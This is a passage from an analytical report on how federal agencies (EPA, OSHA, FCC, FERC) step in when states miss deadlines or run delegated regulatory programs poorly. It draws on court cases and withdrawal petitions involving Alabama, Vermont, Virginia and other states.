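South Dakota had nominally been under both sanctions since February 2024. But the sanctions apply only in nonattainment areas, and South Dakota meets all the federal air standards, so they had no effect there. Sanctions can also stay in place indefinitely. An EPA table archived in 2016 shows East Helena, Montana, still under the offset sanction imposed in July 1995 and the highway sanction imposed in January 1996.

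### Late states and a late EPA

Many states miss these deadlines. The EPA's *Findings of Failure To Submit State Implementation Plan Submittals* (2017) listed 15 states and the District of Columbia that had not submitted required parts of their ozone plans, which had been due in July 2014 or July 2015. None of the clocks started by this finding was still open in May 2026, so the states had either complied or no longer needed to.

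Many state plans used to excuse plants from emission limits during startups, shutdowns and malfunctions. In 2015 the EPA decided that most such exemptions were unlawful and told 45 state and local agencies to correct their plans by November 22, 2016. In January 2022, five years after the deadline, 12 of the 45 had still not submitted a correction, according to the EPA's *Findings of Failure to Submit State Implementation Plan Revisions* (2022).

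The EPA was also late in each of these cases. The table compares the date its finding was due, six months after the state's deadline, with the date the finding appeared.

| Missing plan | State deadline | EPA finding due | EPA finding published | Delay by EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 15 states and D.C. | July 2014 or July 2015 | January 2015 or January 2016 | February 2017 | 1 to 2 years |
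| Hayden, Arizona | April 2015 | October 2015 | March 2016 | 5 months |
| Startup and malfunction rules, 12 agencies | November 2016 | May 2017 | January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| St. Lawrence County, New York | October 2022 | April 2023 | August 2024 | 15 months |
| Miami, Arizona | January 2023 | July 2023 | August 2024 | 12 months |

These few cases are not a random sample, but they expose a weakness in the design. The clocks run from the EPA's finding, not from the day the state missed its deadline, so an agency that delays the finding also delays the sanctions and its own duty to write a federal plan. Complexity does not explain the delay, because the finding only requires checking whether a complete plan has arrived, which the EPA says involves "no significant EPA judgment".

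Politics explains much of the longest delay. In 2017 a new administration asked the court hearing challenges to the 2015 decision to pause the case while the administration reviewed the policy. In 2020 the EPA withdrew its demands to Texas, North Carolina and Iowa and issued a memorandum that accepted some exemptions. The memorandum did not cancel the other demands, so the agency still had a legal duty to issue findings, but it did not issue them. Environmental groups sued in September 2021. Three weeks later the EPA, under another administration, returned to the 2015 policy, and it issued the findings the following January. The change of administration probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuit.

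Those findings made federal plans due in February 2024. A few weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out much of the 2015 decision. The EPA's *Partial Withdrawals of Findings of Failure to Submit State Implementation Plan (SIP)* (2026) then removed the deadlines for sanctions and federal plans wherever the ruling had ended the states' obligation. The *Regulatory Tracker* kept by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP) dates the withdrawal to June 12, 2026 and lists six affected jurisdictions. The EPA had found 13 agencies late, including West Virginia, which it added in 2023. Seven of them still had no fully approved correction, and the EPA mentioned no federal plan for any of those seven.

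These places still had air rules during the lapse. A state's previously approved plan stays in force while its replacement is in dispute, so the public loses only the improvement the new plan would have made. A new field with no earlier rules would lack that protection.

### Suing the EPA to meet its deadlines

The Act allows any person to sue the EPA for failing to perform a duty that leaves it no discretion. Suits over missed deadlines are usually simple to argue because the judge mainly needs to know whether the date has passed. The judge can order the agency to act by a new date, but the two sides often agree on one in a consent decree, a settlement that the court can enforce.

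Citizens' groups have relied on such suits from the start. The 1970 Act gave the EPA only six months to replace a missing or inadequate state plan. *Urban Air Quality Litigation Under the Clean Air Act* (Baron, 1990) describes how the agency avoided doing so after Congress tightened the law in 1977, by delaying decisions on weak plans, giving states extra time and approving plans on condition that the states would fix them later. By 1987, the last deadline for cities to have clean air, the EPA had still not made a final decision on many plans due in 1979.

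In *McCarthy v. Thomas*, residents asked a court to order federal carbon monoxide plans for Phoenix and Tucson. The EPA cited administrative and political difficulties and argued that federal plans should be a last resort because those it wrote in the 1970s had met resistance. The court found the statute clear and ordered the plans. A court in Wisconsin ordered a federal ozone plan for the Chicago area, and the EPA settled suits over Los Angeles, Sacramento and Ventura County by promising federal plans. Baron represented the plaintiffs in the Arizona case and is not a neutral source, but the rulings support the account.

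These victories were limited because a court can make an agency carry out a statutory duty but cannot stop the legislature from removing that duty once the fallback starts to impose burdens. Congress lengthened the six-month deadline to two years in 1990. The EPA eventually completed a federal plan for the three California areas in February 1995, and Congress cancelled it that April.

Phoenix also shows how one delay can lead to another. The area missed an ozone deadline in August 2021, and the EPA moved it into a stricter category in October 2022. That was eight months late, according to *Comments of Public Interest Groups* (2025), filed by PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, and its allies. The stricter category required a new plan by January 1, 2023, which left Arizona less than three months. The state missed that date, and the EPA issued a finding of failure to submit.

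The EPA next had to decide whether Phoenix had met its later deadline. A proposed consent decree gave the agency until February 3, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Settlement Sets Deadlines for Clean-Air Decisions in Two Areas*. In March the agency published its finding that Phoenix would have met the standard if not for pollution from abroad. Four environmental groups, represented by the law firm Earthjustice, challenged that finding in a *Petition for Review* (2026). The decree could force the EPA to make a decision, but the groups needed a second, harder lawsuit to contest that decision.

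### Greenhouse gas permits in Texas

The EPA can move quickly when it wants to. In 2010 it set greenhouse gas limits for new cars. It read the Act as therefore requiring anyone building or expanding a very large industrial plant from January 2, 2011 to have a permit covering greenhouse gases. The agency told 13 states to change their plans so they could issue these permits. Most cooperated, and several accepted a temporary federal program, but Texas refused. In August 2010 its attorney general and chief environmental regulator wrote that the state had "neither the authority nor the intention" to require the permits.

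Under the usual process, there would have been a period when federal law required a permit that no office in Texas would issue, so companies could not lawfully have started construction. The EPA instead used its power to correct its own past mistakes. In December 2010 it declared that it should not have fully approved the Texas permit program in 1992, because the program made no provision for pollutants regulated later. It then immediately put a federal permit program in place.

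Texas argued that it was entitled to time to revise its plan. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case two to one in 2013. The majority reasoned that the Act itself required the permits, so the federal program had not injured Texas or its companies. Without that program, nobody could have given them the permits they needed.

For nearly four years, companies applied to the EPA's Dallas office for a greenhouse gas permit and to the state for permits covering other pollutants. They complained of delays, and industry groups supported a 2013 law directing the state agency to issue the greenhouse gas permits itself. The EPA approved the new state program and ended its own in November 2014. By then the Supreme Court had limited the greenhouse gas permit requirement to plants that already needed a permit for other pollutants.

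The state gave in for much the same reason that legislatures passed insurance laws in the 1940s. The fallback was inconvenient for an organized industry, which lobbied the state to take the work back. In Hayden, by contrast, the smelter had nothing to gain from a quicker plan.

### Pollution that crosses state lines

A state has little reason to spend money on cleaner air for its neighbors, so the Act's good neighbor provision requires each state's plan to prevent pollution that contributes significantly to bad air in another state. Upwind states have often ignored it. Their plans for the 2008 ozone standard were due in March 2011, and in July 2015 the EPA found that 24 states had not submitted the part on cross-state pollution. It issued federal plans for 22 states in 2016. The D.C. Circuit held in 2019 that these plans did not require enough cuts by the deadlines for downwind states to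 meet the standard, so the agency issued stricter plans for 12 states in 2021, ten years after the state plans were due.

The main legal question was whether the EPA must give a state another chance to write its own plan after calculating how much pollution the state must cut. In 2011 the agency calculated limits for 27 states under older standards and, at the same time, imposed federal plans to meet those limits. The states objected that they could not have written adequate plans before they knew how much they had to cut. The D.C. Circuit agreed and struck the program down in 2012.

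The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to two in *EPA v. EME Homer City* (2014). Once the EPA disapproves a state's plan or finds it missing, the statute requires the agency to issue a federal plan and lets it do so at any time in the next two years. Congress had not required the EPA to calculate each state's share first. The dissenters thought this deprived states of their leading role in deciding how to cut pollution. The states had a fair complaint, since each state's share depends on how much other states pollute and what the cuts cost. But requiring the EPA to give them a second chance would have added years to an already very slow process.

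The ruling allowed the EPA to act promptly, but the agency still had to write a plan that courts would uphold. States had to submit plans for the stricter 2015 ozone standard by October 2018. In February 2023 the EPA rejected the cross-state portions of 21 states' plans, and it soon issued a federal plan covering power plants and several other industries in 23 states. States and companies challenged the rejections, and appeals courts suspended them for 12 states. While the suspensions lasted, the federal plan could not apply in those states, which accounted for more than 70 percent of the emissions it was meant to address.

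In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the federal plan while the litigation continued. The majority thought the EPA had probably failed to explain why the same cuts would still make sense if many states dropped out. Justice Barrett, writing for the dissenters, doubted that the number of states had affected the EPA's calculations. The agency suspended the plan in the remaining states later that year. In March 2025, under a new administration, it announced it would reconsider the whole plan.

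The EPA can lawfully avoid running a federal plan by approving a state's plan, which ends its duty to step in. The EPA judges those plans itself, and it can reverse an earlier rejection if it can justify the change. Opponents can challenge the approval, but they have to argue about air modeling and costs, which is much harder than showing that the agency missed a deadline. The mandatory duty constrains an unwilling administration most when a state has submitted nothing, and even then someone has to sue to enforce it.

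Clint Woods, a former EPA air official under President Trump who now heads Indiana's environment agency, wants state air plans to count as presumptively approved if the EPA takes too long, according to Inside EPA's *Clean Air Report*. The EPA's duty to issue a federal plan now continues when the agency delays, but under this proposal the delay could end that duty.

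## Federal power to withdraw state programs for water, mining and workplace safety

The EPA must replace a failed state air plan within two years. For water pollution, coal mining and workplace safety, federal officials can usually choose whether to take over a failing state program, and they rarely do. No state has ever lost its whole program of water discharge permits, although citizens have petitioned the EPA dozens of times to withdraw one. Many of the petitions led states to promise changes, and some led to new laws. States have been less reliable about keeping promises that required more staff or annoyed a local industry.

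### From petition to withdrawal

The Clean Water Act requires a permit to discharge pollution from a pipe, ditch or similar source into the waters it covers. The EPA issues these National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) permits by default. A state that wants to issue them itself sends the EPA a description of its program and the laws behind it. The agency must approve the program unless the state lacks some necessary power, such as the power to punish violations. By July 2025 the EPA had authorized 47 states and the U.S. Virgin Islands, according to EPA's *NPDES State Program Withdrawal Petitions*. The EPA still issues the permits in Massachusetts, New Hampshire and New Mexico.

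EPA rules allow the agency to take a program back if the state's laws are no longer adequate, for example because a court struck one down. The agency can also do so if the state fails to issue permits, issues defective ones or excludes the public from the process, or if it ignores violations, seeks penalties that are too small or neglects inspections. The same applies if the state breaks its written agreement with the EPA or lacks an adequate way to set limits that protect a particular river or lake.

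Any interested person can petition for withdrawal. The EPA must answer in writing, but no rule sets a deadline. It may investigate informally and may then order formal proceedings, which include a public hearing. If the EPA determines after the hearing that the state is not running the program properly, the state gets a reasonable time, at most 90 days, to fix the problem. If the state does not fix it, the agency "shall withdraw" its approval.

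That duty gives the EPA a strong reason to avoid starting withdrawal proceedings, because the agency would prefer not to run state programs. Hammond and Markell (2013) make this point in *Administrative Proxies for Judicial Review* after studying how the EPA handles petitions.

### Fifty-eight petitions

Hammond and Markell collected 58 petitions filed between 1987 and 2011 under the main environmental statutes, 41 of which involved water permits. The EPA investigated about 95 percent of the 58 informally. It chose to open formal proceedings on only four, three over air permits and one over hazardous waste. None of these four ended in withdrawal. The EPA opened a fifth proceeding, over Alabama's drinking water program, because a court had ruled that the agency misread the statute.

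The 40 petitions that Hammond and Markell could date took an average of 4.4 years to resolve, with a median of 3 years. Two took 14 years.

The EPA formally denied about 55 percent of the petitions, but the agency often negotiates corrections with the state and then denies the petition because the problems are resolved. Excluding pending petitions, Hammond and Markell counted 153 complaints about state programs and found measurable changes on 81 (53 percent). Their *Online Appendix* (2013) records at least one change after 21 of the 41 water petitions and none after the other 20, some of which were still open.

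These figures probably overstate the effect of the process. Hammond and Markell counted a change if the state had committed to something an outsider could verify, but they did not check whether the state then did it. They also could not tell how many of the changes would have happened without a petition, although after reading the files they concluded that petitions were at least part of the reason.

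The EPA's online list of water petitions includes a status for withdrawn programs, which the agency says "would apply if" it ever withdrew one. Even strong criticism from inside the agency has not led to a withdrawal. In *Conditions in the U.S. Virgin Islands Warrant EPA Withdrawing Approval* (2015), the EPA Office of Inspector General found that the territory had not met requirements under the air, water and drinking water statutes, and called for a federal takeover of some of its programs. Ten years later the territory still had authority to issue discharge permits.

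### Alabama and the choice not to begin

In January 2010, 14 environmental groups asked the EPA to withdraw Alabama's water permit program, alleging 26 violations. The agency rejected 20 of the allegations in April 2014 and put off deciding the other six. By then the state regulator's funding had fallen to a fraction of its 2010 level, according to the Alabama Rivers Alliance's *Petition to the Environmental Protection Agency*. The groups sued, but the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case in 2015 because the EPA had not finished deciding the petition. The EPA rejected the remaining allegations in January 2017, and seven of the groups went back to court over four of the original 26.

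One complaint was that Alabama's newspaper notices sent readers to a website for the location of a proposed discharge, though a third of the state's households had no high-speed internet. Federal rules require the newspaper notice to describe the location. The EPA agreed that the rule required this, but decided to encourage Alabama to add more detail and took no further action. Another complaint was that Alabama did not inspect every major discharger each year. The rule requires states to have "procedures and ability" for annual inspections, and EPA policy had set a goal of one every two years. The other two complaints were about board members with financial conflicts, who recused themselves from water decisions, and the regulator's inability to sue other state agencies.

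The groups lost on all four. Gayles wrote for the court in *Cahaba Riverkeeper v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019) that the statute requires withdrawal only after the EPA has judged that the state is failing, and that the agency need not begin proceedings over any single violation. The court called withdrawal a "drastic remedy". It added that the EPA's discretion has limits and that the agency cannot excuse states from their obligations, but it declined to say when the EPA would have to act.

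A federal trial court in Indiana had taken a stricter view in 2000, holding that the EPA must start proceedings if it actually knows of widespread failures in a state. Most courts have rejected that rule, but without something like it the agency can avoid its duty to withdraw by never holding the hearing. The EPA has long argued that mandatory withdrawal for any violation would be "draconian". That is a good objection to such an extreme rule, but the Indiana court's rule applied only to widespread failures. A stronger objection is that judges would have to decide how bad a whole state program is, which is much harder than checking whether an air deadline has passed.

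The Eleventh Circuit also deferred to the EPA's reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024, so a new case about conflicted board members might be decided differently. The main holding looks safer, because the court based it on the lack of any text requiring the EPA to begin withdrawal proceedings.

### Vermont's corrections

The 2008 petition against Vermont ended in a plan of corrections. Murphy, who worked on it for the petitioners, used the phrase "happy endings" in the title of an article about it. The petition counted about 2,500 significant violations of water permits over 11 years, only 12 of which had led to formal enforcement. But the EPA's review found that most of the violations did not meet the federal definition of "significant" and that the state had handled the rest acceptably.

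EPA investigators agreed with the petition on other points, and Vermont changed its rules. A 2012 law required the state to answer citizens' complaints in writing and to let the public comment on settlements with polluters. In May 2013, Vermont also tightened a policy that let polluters pay for an environmental project instead of paying a fine. It removed exceptions for towns, which could in principle have counted projects the law already required of them.

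The farm problem was harder. Vermont had never issued a federal discharge permit to a large livestock farm, and it left most enforcement on farms to its agriculture agency, which also promotes farming. Under the 2013 plan, the state's environmental regulator promised a general permit for medium-sized farms, at least 12 inspections that year, and permits for farms that had discharged waste and not fixed the cause. The regulator would also have final authority over the agriculture agency when a farm broke the rules.

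Three environmental groups filed a second petition in 2022. In September 2024, EPA officials wrote to Vermont that it had not complied with the 2013 plan. The state had 37 large livestock operations, 104 medium ones and about 1,000 small farms that might need permits, but it had still not issued any individual permits. No farm had applied for the general permit. When inspectors saw a farm discharging waste, the state usually let the farmer fix the problem without requiring a permit or imposing a penalty.

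The EPA wrote that the law did not let it take over only the farm permits. If it made a final finding against Vermont, it would start the process of taking over the whole program, including permits for sewage plants and factories that nobody in this dispute had complained about. The Independent reported that Anson Tebbetts, who ran the state's agriculture agency, answered that the dispute concerned only "a handful of farmers". It is hard to believe that an agency would carry out a threat so much larger than the problem.

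In December 2024 the Vermont Agency of Natural Resources accepted that its farm program broke federal law and proposed a four-year plan to fix it. EPA (2025) replied in January, referring to seven "major and longstanding deficiencies", and the state agreed to revise the plan by March 18. That month, the Vermont Agency of Natural Resources (2025) disclosed that the farm permit program had one manager and one other employee. More than 16 years after the first petition, the state was still planning to hire staff to do the work.

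### Where power did return

The 1977 mining act, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Hodel*, lets the federal government take over all or part of a state's program. The Interior Department conditionally approved Tennessee's coal mining program in 1982, but federal officials found serious weaknesses in inspection and enforcement and took over those tasks in the spring of 1984. The legislature then repealed most of the state's mining law, and a federal program replaced the state program on October 1, 1984.

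Federal officials began taking over Tennessee's coal mining program, and the takeover was completed when the state gave the program up. The legislature did not want to pay for regulation, and losing the program relieved it of that expense, so the threat of losing it could hardly have worked. The federal government's job as fallback regulator was also manageable, because Tennessee's coal industry was much smaller than neighboring Kentucky's. The arrangement lasted for decades. In 2018 the legislature passed a law to seek the program back.

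Florida's wetland permits returned to federal control differently, through a lawsuit. The Clean Water Act has a separate permit for filling wetlands or dredging, which the Army Corps of Engineers issues unless a state takes over the job. Florida became the third state to do so, after Michigan and New Jersey, when the EPA approved its program in December 2020. Environmental groups sued, and in February 2024 Randolph Moss, a federal judge in Washington, threw out the approval because federal agencies had not properly assessed the program's effects on endangered species.

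Permitting went back to the Corps at once, along with roughly a thousand pending applications. Florida appealed, but both Moss and the D.C. Circuit refused to let it keep issuing permits during the appeal. The Corps already had some capacity because it had remained responsible for certain waters in Florida. Power returned quickly and completely, but the cause was a defect in the original federal approval, which the EPA defended in court, rather than poor regulation by Florida.

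Hammond and Markell also found two withdrawals of state authority over air permits that did not start with petitions. Maryland's interim approval expired in December 2001, but the change was largely formal because the state gained authority to run the federal permit program the same day. The EPA's 2002 withdrawal in California had more effect. State law exempted farms from air permits, and the EPA withdrew the state's authority over farms only. It could do this because it did not also have to take over permitting for every factory and refinery in the state. California's legislature ended the exemption the next year.

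### Arizona's workplace safety plan

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can also put pressure on a state without withdrawing its program. A state may run its own workplace safety plan if the plan is at least as effective as federal regulation. Once OSHA gives a plan final approval, federal inspectors generally stop enforcing the rules it covers. OSHA can later revoke the final approval but leave the state plan in place, so that federal and state inspectors both have authority.

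In June 2021 OSHA issued an emergency rule to protect health care workers from Covid-19, and Arizona did not adopt an equivalent. In April 2022 OSHA proposed to revoke the final approval it had given Arizona in 1985. OSHA had withdrawn most of the emergency rule by then, but it cited Arizona's longer record of failing to adopt equivalent standards and of penalties below the federal level.

Arizona raised its maximum penalties, adopted several of the missing standards and passed a law that made it easier to issue emergency rules. OSHA dropped the proposal in February 2023, ten months after making it. The water petitions took far longer. OSHA had the means to carry out the formal step it had announced, and the state could meet most of OSHA's demands by changing laws and rules, without rebuilding an inspection service.

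### What a takeover costs the EPA

The EPA would need people and money to run a state's program. It has handed about 96 percent of the eligible programs to the states, so it has few spare permit writers. Hammond and Markell cite one legal scholar's account of a state that offered to return part of a program. The EPA "reacted with abject horror" and negotiated a last-minute deal to prevent the return. A takeover could also make pollution worse if it stretched the agency's staff too thin.

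Takeovers are also very difficult politically, because they offend state officials and their allies in Congress and inconvenience permit holders. Murphy reports that when the 2008 petition arrived, Vermont's deputy environment secretary warned that residents would have to go to Boston for their permits. The EPA's Boston office already issues permits for Massachusetts and New Hampshire, so a takeover was more practical in Vermont than in Alabama. In 2000 the head of the EPA's water permits division told regional offices to make every effort to settle petitions without formal proceedings.

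These costs also limit what the EPA can get in a negotiation. Let *B* be the value to the EPA of the improvement a takeover would bring, and *K* the full cost of the takeover, including the political cost. Suppose the state offers to make a fraction *s* of the improvement itself, at no cost to the EPA. The agency does better to take over only if

*B* − *K* > *s* × *B*, or equivalently *s* < 1 − *K* / *B*.

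In an invented example with *B* at 20 and *K* at 12, the state has to offer 40 percent of the improvement to keep its program. If *K* rises to 18, 10 percent is enough, and if *K* is 20 or more, the state need not offer anything. A threat that is never carried out can therefore produce real corrections, but the corrections shrink as takeover gets more expensive. The formula also assumes the state does what it offers. If the EPA accepts a promise and checks it ten years later, as it more or less did in Vermont, the state can offer a great deal and deliver much less.

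The state agency that receives the threat may be unable to comply. *North Carolina National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Permit Program* (Wright, 2024) describes a 2024 petition against the state. The petitioners blame the legislature, which they say underfunded the state's environmental regulator for more than a decade and helped block limits on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Lawmakers who dislike strict permits would presumably dislike federal ones even more, so their loss from a takeover, *L* in the earlier inequality, could be large. But that matters little if they think the EPA will never act.

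### Does an unused threat work?

Hammond and Markell reject the common view that the EPA's power to withdraw state programs is meaningless because the agency never uses it. They have a point, since the EPA would never have to carry out a threat that worked perfectly. But there would also be no withdrawals if nobody believed the threat, so the number of withdrawals cannot show whether the power is effective.

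A better test would compare states that faced petitions with states that had similar problems but no petitions. It would measure permits, inspections and pollution several years later, not commitments. Nobody appears to have done this for water permits, and it would be difficult because the EPA's data on state performance are incomplete and petitioners choose their targets.

Louisiana shows why the later check matters. After a 2001 petition, the EPA and the state agreed on seven performance measures. In December 2004 the agency found that Louisiana had completed all seven and praised its "marked improvement". But about seven years later, the EPA's inspector general found that the state had the lowest enforcement levels in its region.

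The few cases suggest that states do more once federal officials take a formal step. Wisconsin, Ohio and Oregon took corrective action after the EPA issued formal notices about their air permit programs, and Arizona acted within months of OSHA's proposal. However, federal officials may save formal action for problems that a state can fix easily. Oregon's legislature, for example, only had to amend a statute on who could sue over a permit, while Vermont needed inspectors who would enforce the law against farmers.

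## Federal takeover when state utility commissions miss a deadline

State utility commissions settle disputes between local telephone companies, and in many states they also decide where companies may build power lines. Under laws from 1996 and 2005, a federal agency can take over some of these cases if the state does not decide them in time. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over several telephone disputes in Virginia, where the state commission had declined to apply federal law. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has never issued a power line permit under the 2005 law.

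### Nine months to settle a telephone dispute

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition. A new company has to connect its network to the established company's, or its customers cannot call most of their neighbors. The two companies negotiate an interconnection agreement, which covers prices and technical arrangements. If they cannot agree, either can ask the state commission to arbitrate, and the commission imposes terms that meet federal standards.

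Under Title 47 of the U.S. Code, a company can ask for arbitration between the 135th and 160th day after the established company receives the request to negotiate. The state commission must settle every open issue within nine months of the request to negotiate, which leaves it about four months to arbitrate.

If a state commission "fails to act to carry out its responsibility", section 252(e)(5) of the Communications Act requires the FCC to take over the case within 90 days of receiving notice and to act in the state's place. The state keeps its authority over all other agreements. A company cannot also sue the state commission for doing nothing, because the takeover and court review of the FCC's decision are the only remedies.

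The FCC can take notice of a failure on its own initiative, and the state and the companies then have 15 days to comment, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule. The company that wants an agreement can also start the 90-day period by filing a petition. This avoids a weakness of the air pollution law, under which deadlines start to run only when the EPA publishes a finding.

The companies must submit a completed agreement to the state commission for approval. If the commission does not respond, the agreement counts as approved after 90 days, or after 30 days if it was arbitrated, so the FCC does not need to step in at that stage.

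### What counts as a failure to act

In 1996 the FCC said it would not take "an expansive view" of what counts as a failure to act. Under its rule, a state commission failed to act if it did not respond to a request for mediation or arbitration within a reasonable time, or did not finish an arbitration by the deadline.

In the first takeover, the FCC went beyond its own rule. Telephone companies paid each other for completing local calls, and it was unclear whether a dial-up call to an internet provider was local. Starpower, a new competitor in Virginia, asked the state commission to decide this under its existing agreements with two established companies. The commission declined and suggested that Starpower go to the FCC. The FCC (2000) acknowledged that its rule did not cover a dispute over the meaning of an existing agreement, but it took the case anyway because Virginia had explicitly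 refused to act. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of April 2002, the FCC rejected the complaint against Verizon Virginia but found in Starpower's favor against Verizon South. The D.C. Circuit threw out the Verizon Virginia ruling in 2003.

A Massachusetts case set the limit on federal takeover. Global NAPs, which served many internet providers, filed a similar complaint against Verizon with the state regulator in April 1999. In May, in an order about an identically worded agreement, the regulator said the question was unresolved. It then did nothing about the Global NAPs complaint for months, and in December the company petitioned the FCC to take over. The regulator dismissed the complaint 78 days after the petition, reasoning that its May order had already settled the matter, although that order had expressly left the question open.

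FCC staff denied the petition on the 89th day, and the full commission later agreed. In *Global NAPs, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002), the D.C. Circuit upheld the denial. The judges accepted that the state's reasoning might have been faulty or even incomprehensible, but wrote that "fails to act" suggests "incomplete action or no action, not misguided action". Global NAPs could challenge the state's dismissal in court, but could not ask the FCC to correct it.

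This is nearly as lenient as the Supreme Court's reading of the insurance statute, under which a state law can keep federal regulators out even if no one enforces it. The leniency does less harm here because a company can challenge a bad decision in court. Under the rule, companies also know where to take their complaint, so they don't have to pursue both routes at once. The petition may have hurried the Massachusetts regulator, which had ignored the complaint for nearly eight months before the petition was filed, though the dismissal came in a ruling on the related case.

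Eight takeover requests from 1997 to 2002, which are not a complete count, give a rough idea of how the FCC has used the clause.

| Company | State | FCC decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | Missouri | 1997 | Denied |
| Low Tech Designs | Illinois, Georgia and South Carolina | 1997 | Denied |
| Global NAPs | Massachusetts | 2000 | Denied |
| Starpower | Virginia | 2000 | Granted |
| WorldCom | Virginia | 2001 | Granted |
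| Cox | Virginia | 2001 | Granted |
| AT&T | Virginia | 2001 | Granted |
| Supra | Florida | 2002 | Denied |

The FCC's list of *2002 Releases* records the Supra denial. In the Missouri case, the agency said that a state could fail to act by issuing a general order that left some issues undecided, but only if a company had raised those issues "clearly and specifically". It concluded that Missouri had decided every issue MCI had raised that way. The FCC granted four of the eight requests, all from Virginia, where the state commission had openly declined to do the work, and it took no case from a state that was merely slow.

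### Virginia steps aside

The Virginia State Corporation Commission had arbitrated telephone disputes before, and companies had appealed its decisions to federal court, as the 1996 act allowed, making the state a party to the cases. The Eleventh Amendment generally protects states from such suits unless they consent. A federal trial court in Virginia then advised the commission that arbitrating under the federal act waived the state's immunity. The commission believed it had no authority to waive it, so from June 2000 it refused to arbitrate under federal law and offered to arbitrate under Virginia law instead.

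On March 3, 2000, WorldCom had asked Verizon to negotiate a new agreement. The companies spent months arguing about a schedule and whose draft to start from. On August 10, the last day the statute allowed, WorldCom asked the state commission to arbitrate. The commission gave its usual answer on September 13, and WorldCom petitioned the FCC on October 26.

Verizon opposed the takeover, complaining that WorldCom had not negotiated properly and had delivered its arbitration papers a day late. It also predicted "a devastating effect" on the two companies' negotiations in 20 other jurisdictions. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2001) rejected these objections. Verizon still had its full 25 days to respond, and dismissing the petition would have been futile because Virginia had already made clear that it would not act. Virginia's offer to use its own law did not count as acting, since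 the statute requires the arbitrator to apply federal standards. Nobody disputed that the state had failed to carry out its federal role.

The FCC released its order on January 19, 2001, 85 days after the petition. It granted petitions from Cox and AT&T the same month.

The arbitration took much longer. The FCC assigned it to one of its bureau chiefs, and in April 2001 the three companies submitted about 180 issues, some jointly. Verizon added 68 more. FCC staff supervised ten days of settlement talks that summer, which resolved many issues, and held hearings in the fall. The bureau's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2002), released on July 17, 2002, covered everything except prices, which the bureau left for a second order in August 2003.

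The first decision came 18 months after the takeover and more than 28 months after WorldCom's request to negotiate. A state commission would have had nine months from that request. Section 252(e)(5) gives the FCC 90 days to take over a case but sets no deadline for deciding it. The companies caused some of the delay by asking for several postponements. AT&T, Verizon and WorldCom then asked the full FCC to review parts of the decision, as the agency noted when it dealt with the agreements that followed.

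The FCC also returned some of the work to the state. AT&T and WorldCom wanted it to set standards for how well Verizon served its competitors, and penalties for missing them. During the arbitration, the Virginia commission adopted such standards in a separate proceeding and came close to approving penalties. The FCC's bureau insisted that it had the power to decide these issues but left them to the state. A fallback regulator that can return part of a case avoids duplicating work the state is willing to do.

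The threat of losing the cases had no effect on Virginia. Arbitrating risked exposing the state to federal lawsuits, since three federal appeals courts had recently let similar suits go ahead, while refusing meant losing only some complicated disputes between companies. In the earlier inequality, *c* was high and *L* was close to zero. The clause was still useful, because without it WorldCom would have had no arbitrator willing to apply the federal act. A reverting grant can therefore be worth having for its fallback even if the threat does not change the grantee's behavior.

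### Permits for interstate power lines

States have traditionally decided where power lines go. A line that crosses several states needs approval from each, and a state in the middle may have the towers on its land but get little of the electricity. In 2005 Congress added section 216 to the Federal Power Act, which gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) a limited power, known as backstop siting, to issue permits itself.

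Several things had to happen first. The Department of Energy had to find that a shortage of transmission capacity was affecting consumers in an area and designate the area as a national interest electric transmission corridor. FERC could then consider a line there if one of five circumstances applied:

- the state had no authority to approve the line;
- the state could not take the line's benefits to other states into account;
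- the builder did not qualify for a state permit because it served no customers in the state;
- the state had "withheld approval for more than 1 year" after the application or the designation of the corridor, whichever was later;
- the state had approved the line on conditions that made it uneconomic or kept it from significantly reducing congestion.

Even then, FERC also had to find that the line would carry interstate power, serve the public interest, significantly reduce congestion while benefiting consumers, fit national energy policy, and use existing equipment as fully as was reasonable. Three or more states could keep FERC out by forming a compact to site lines together. FERC then had no authority in those states unless the members disagreed.

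### A refusal is not a failure to act

The fourth circumstance covered a state that left an application undecided, but whether it also covered a state that rejected one was unclear. In 2006 FERC decided that it did. One FERC commissioner dissented, and the utility commissions of New York and Minnesota and two community groups challenged the decision in court. Sixteen states filed in support of the challenge.

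In *Piedmont Environmental Council v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2009), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, ruled two to one against FERC. It reasoned that a state withholds approval "for more than 1 year" only if it leaves an application undecided that long, so a denial does not count. The majority also noted that the other four circumstances allowing federal takeover were all fairly narrow. On FERC's reading, a state would lose its authority unless it approved every line in a corridor, and it would be pointless for a commission to weigh a line's costs, safety or effect on the land.

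The Department of Justice defended FERC's position in a Supreme Court brief, *Edison Elec. Inst. v. Piedmont Envtl. Council*, arguing that the statute refers to withheld *approval* and that a state that denies an application has not approved it. A House committee report had described the power as applying where a state "is unable or refuses to site the line". The government also argued that FERC would not automatically overrule a state, because it still had to make the five findings and would consider the state's own record.

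The government's best argument was that, under the court's reading of the fifth circumstance, a state that approved a line with ruinous conditions could lose the case to FERC, while a state that refused the same line could not. That gives a hostile state a reason to refuse a line when it might otherwise have negotiated. The majority's reading of "for more than 1 year" is still the more natural one, and it would have been odd for Congress to take away the states' power to refuse a power line so indirectly. But it meant that any state could prevent a federal takeover by refusing the line within a year.

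The Justice Department nevertheless asked the Supreme Court not to take the case, partly because it did not involve an actual application for a line. The justices declined to hear it on January 19, 2010, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates*. The Chamber, a business lobby, had warned that a state regulator could now block any new line just by denying it on time.

The D.C. Circuit made the same distinction between inaction and refusal in the Massachusetts telephone case, but the consequences differed. A telephone company that loses before a state commission can ask a federal court whether the decision complies with the federal act, whereas after *Piedmont* no federal body could consider whether a power line that a state had refused was in the national interest.

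### The missing corridors

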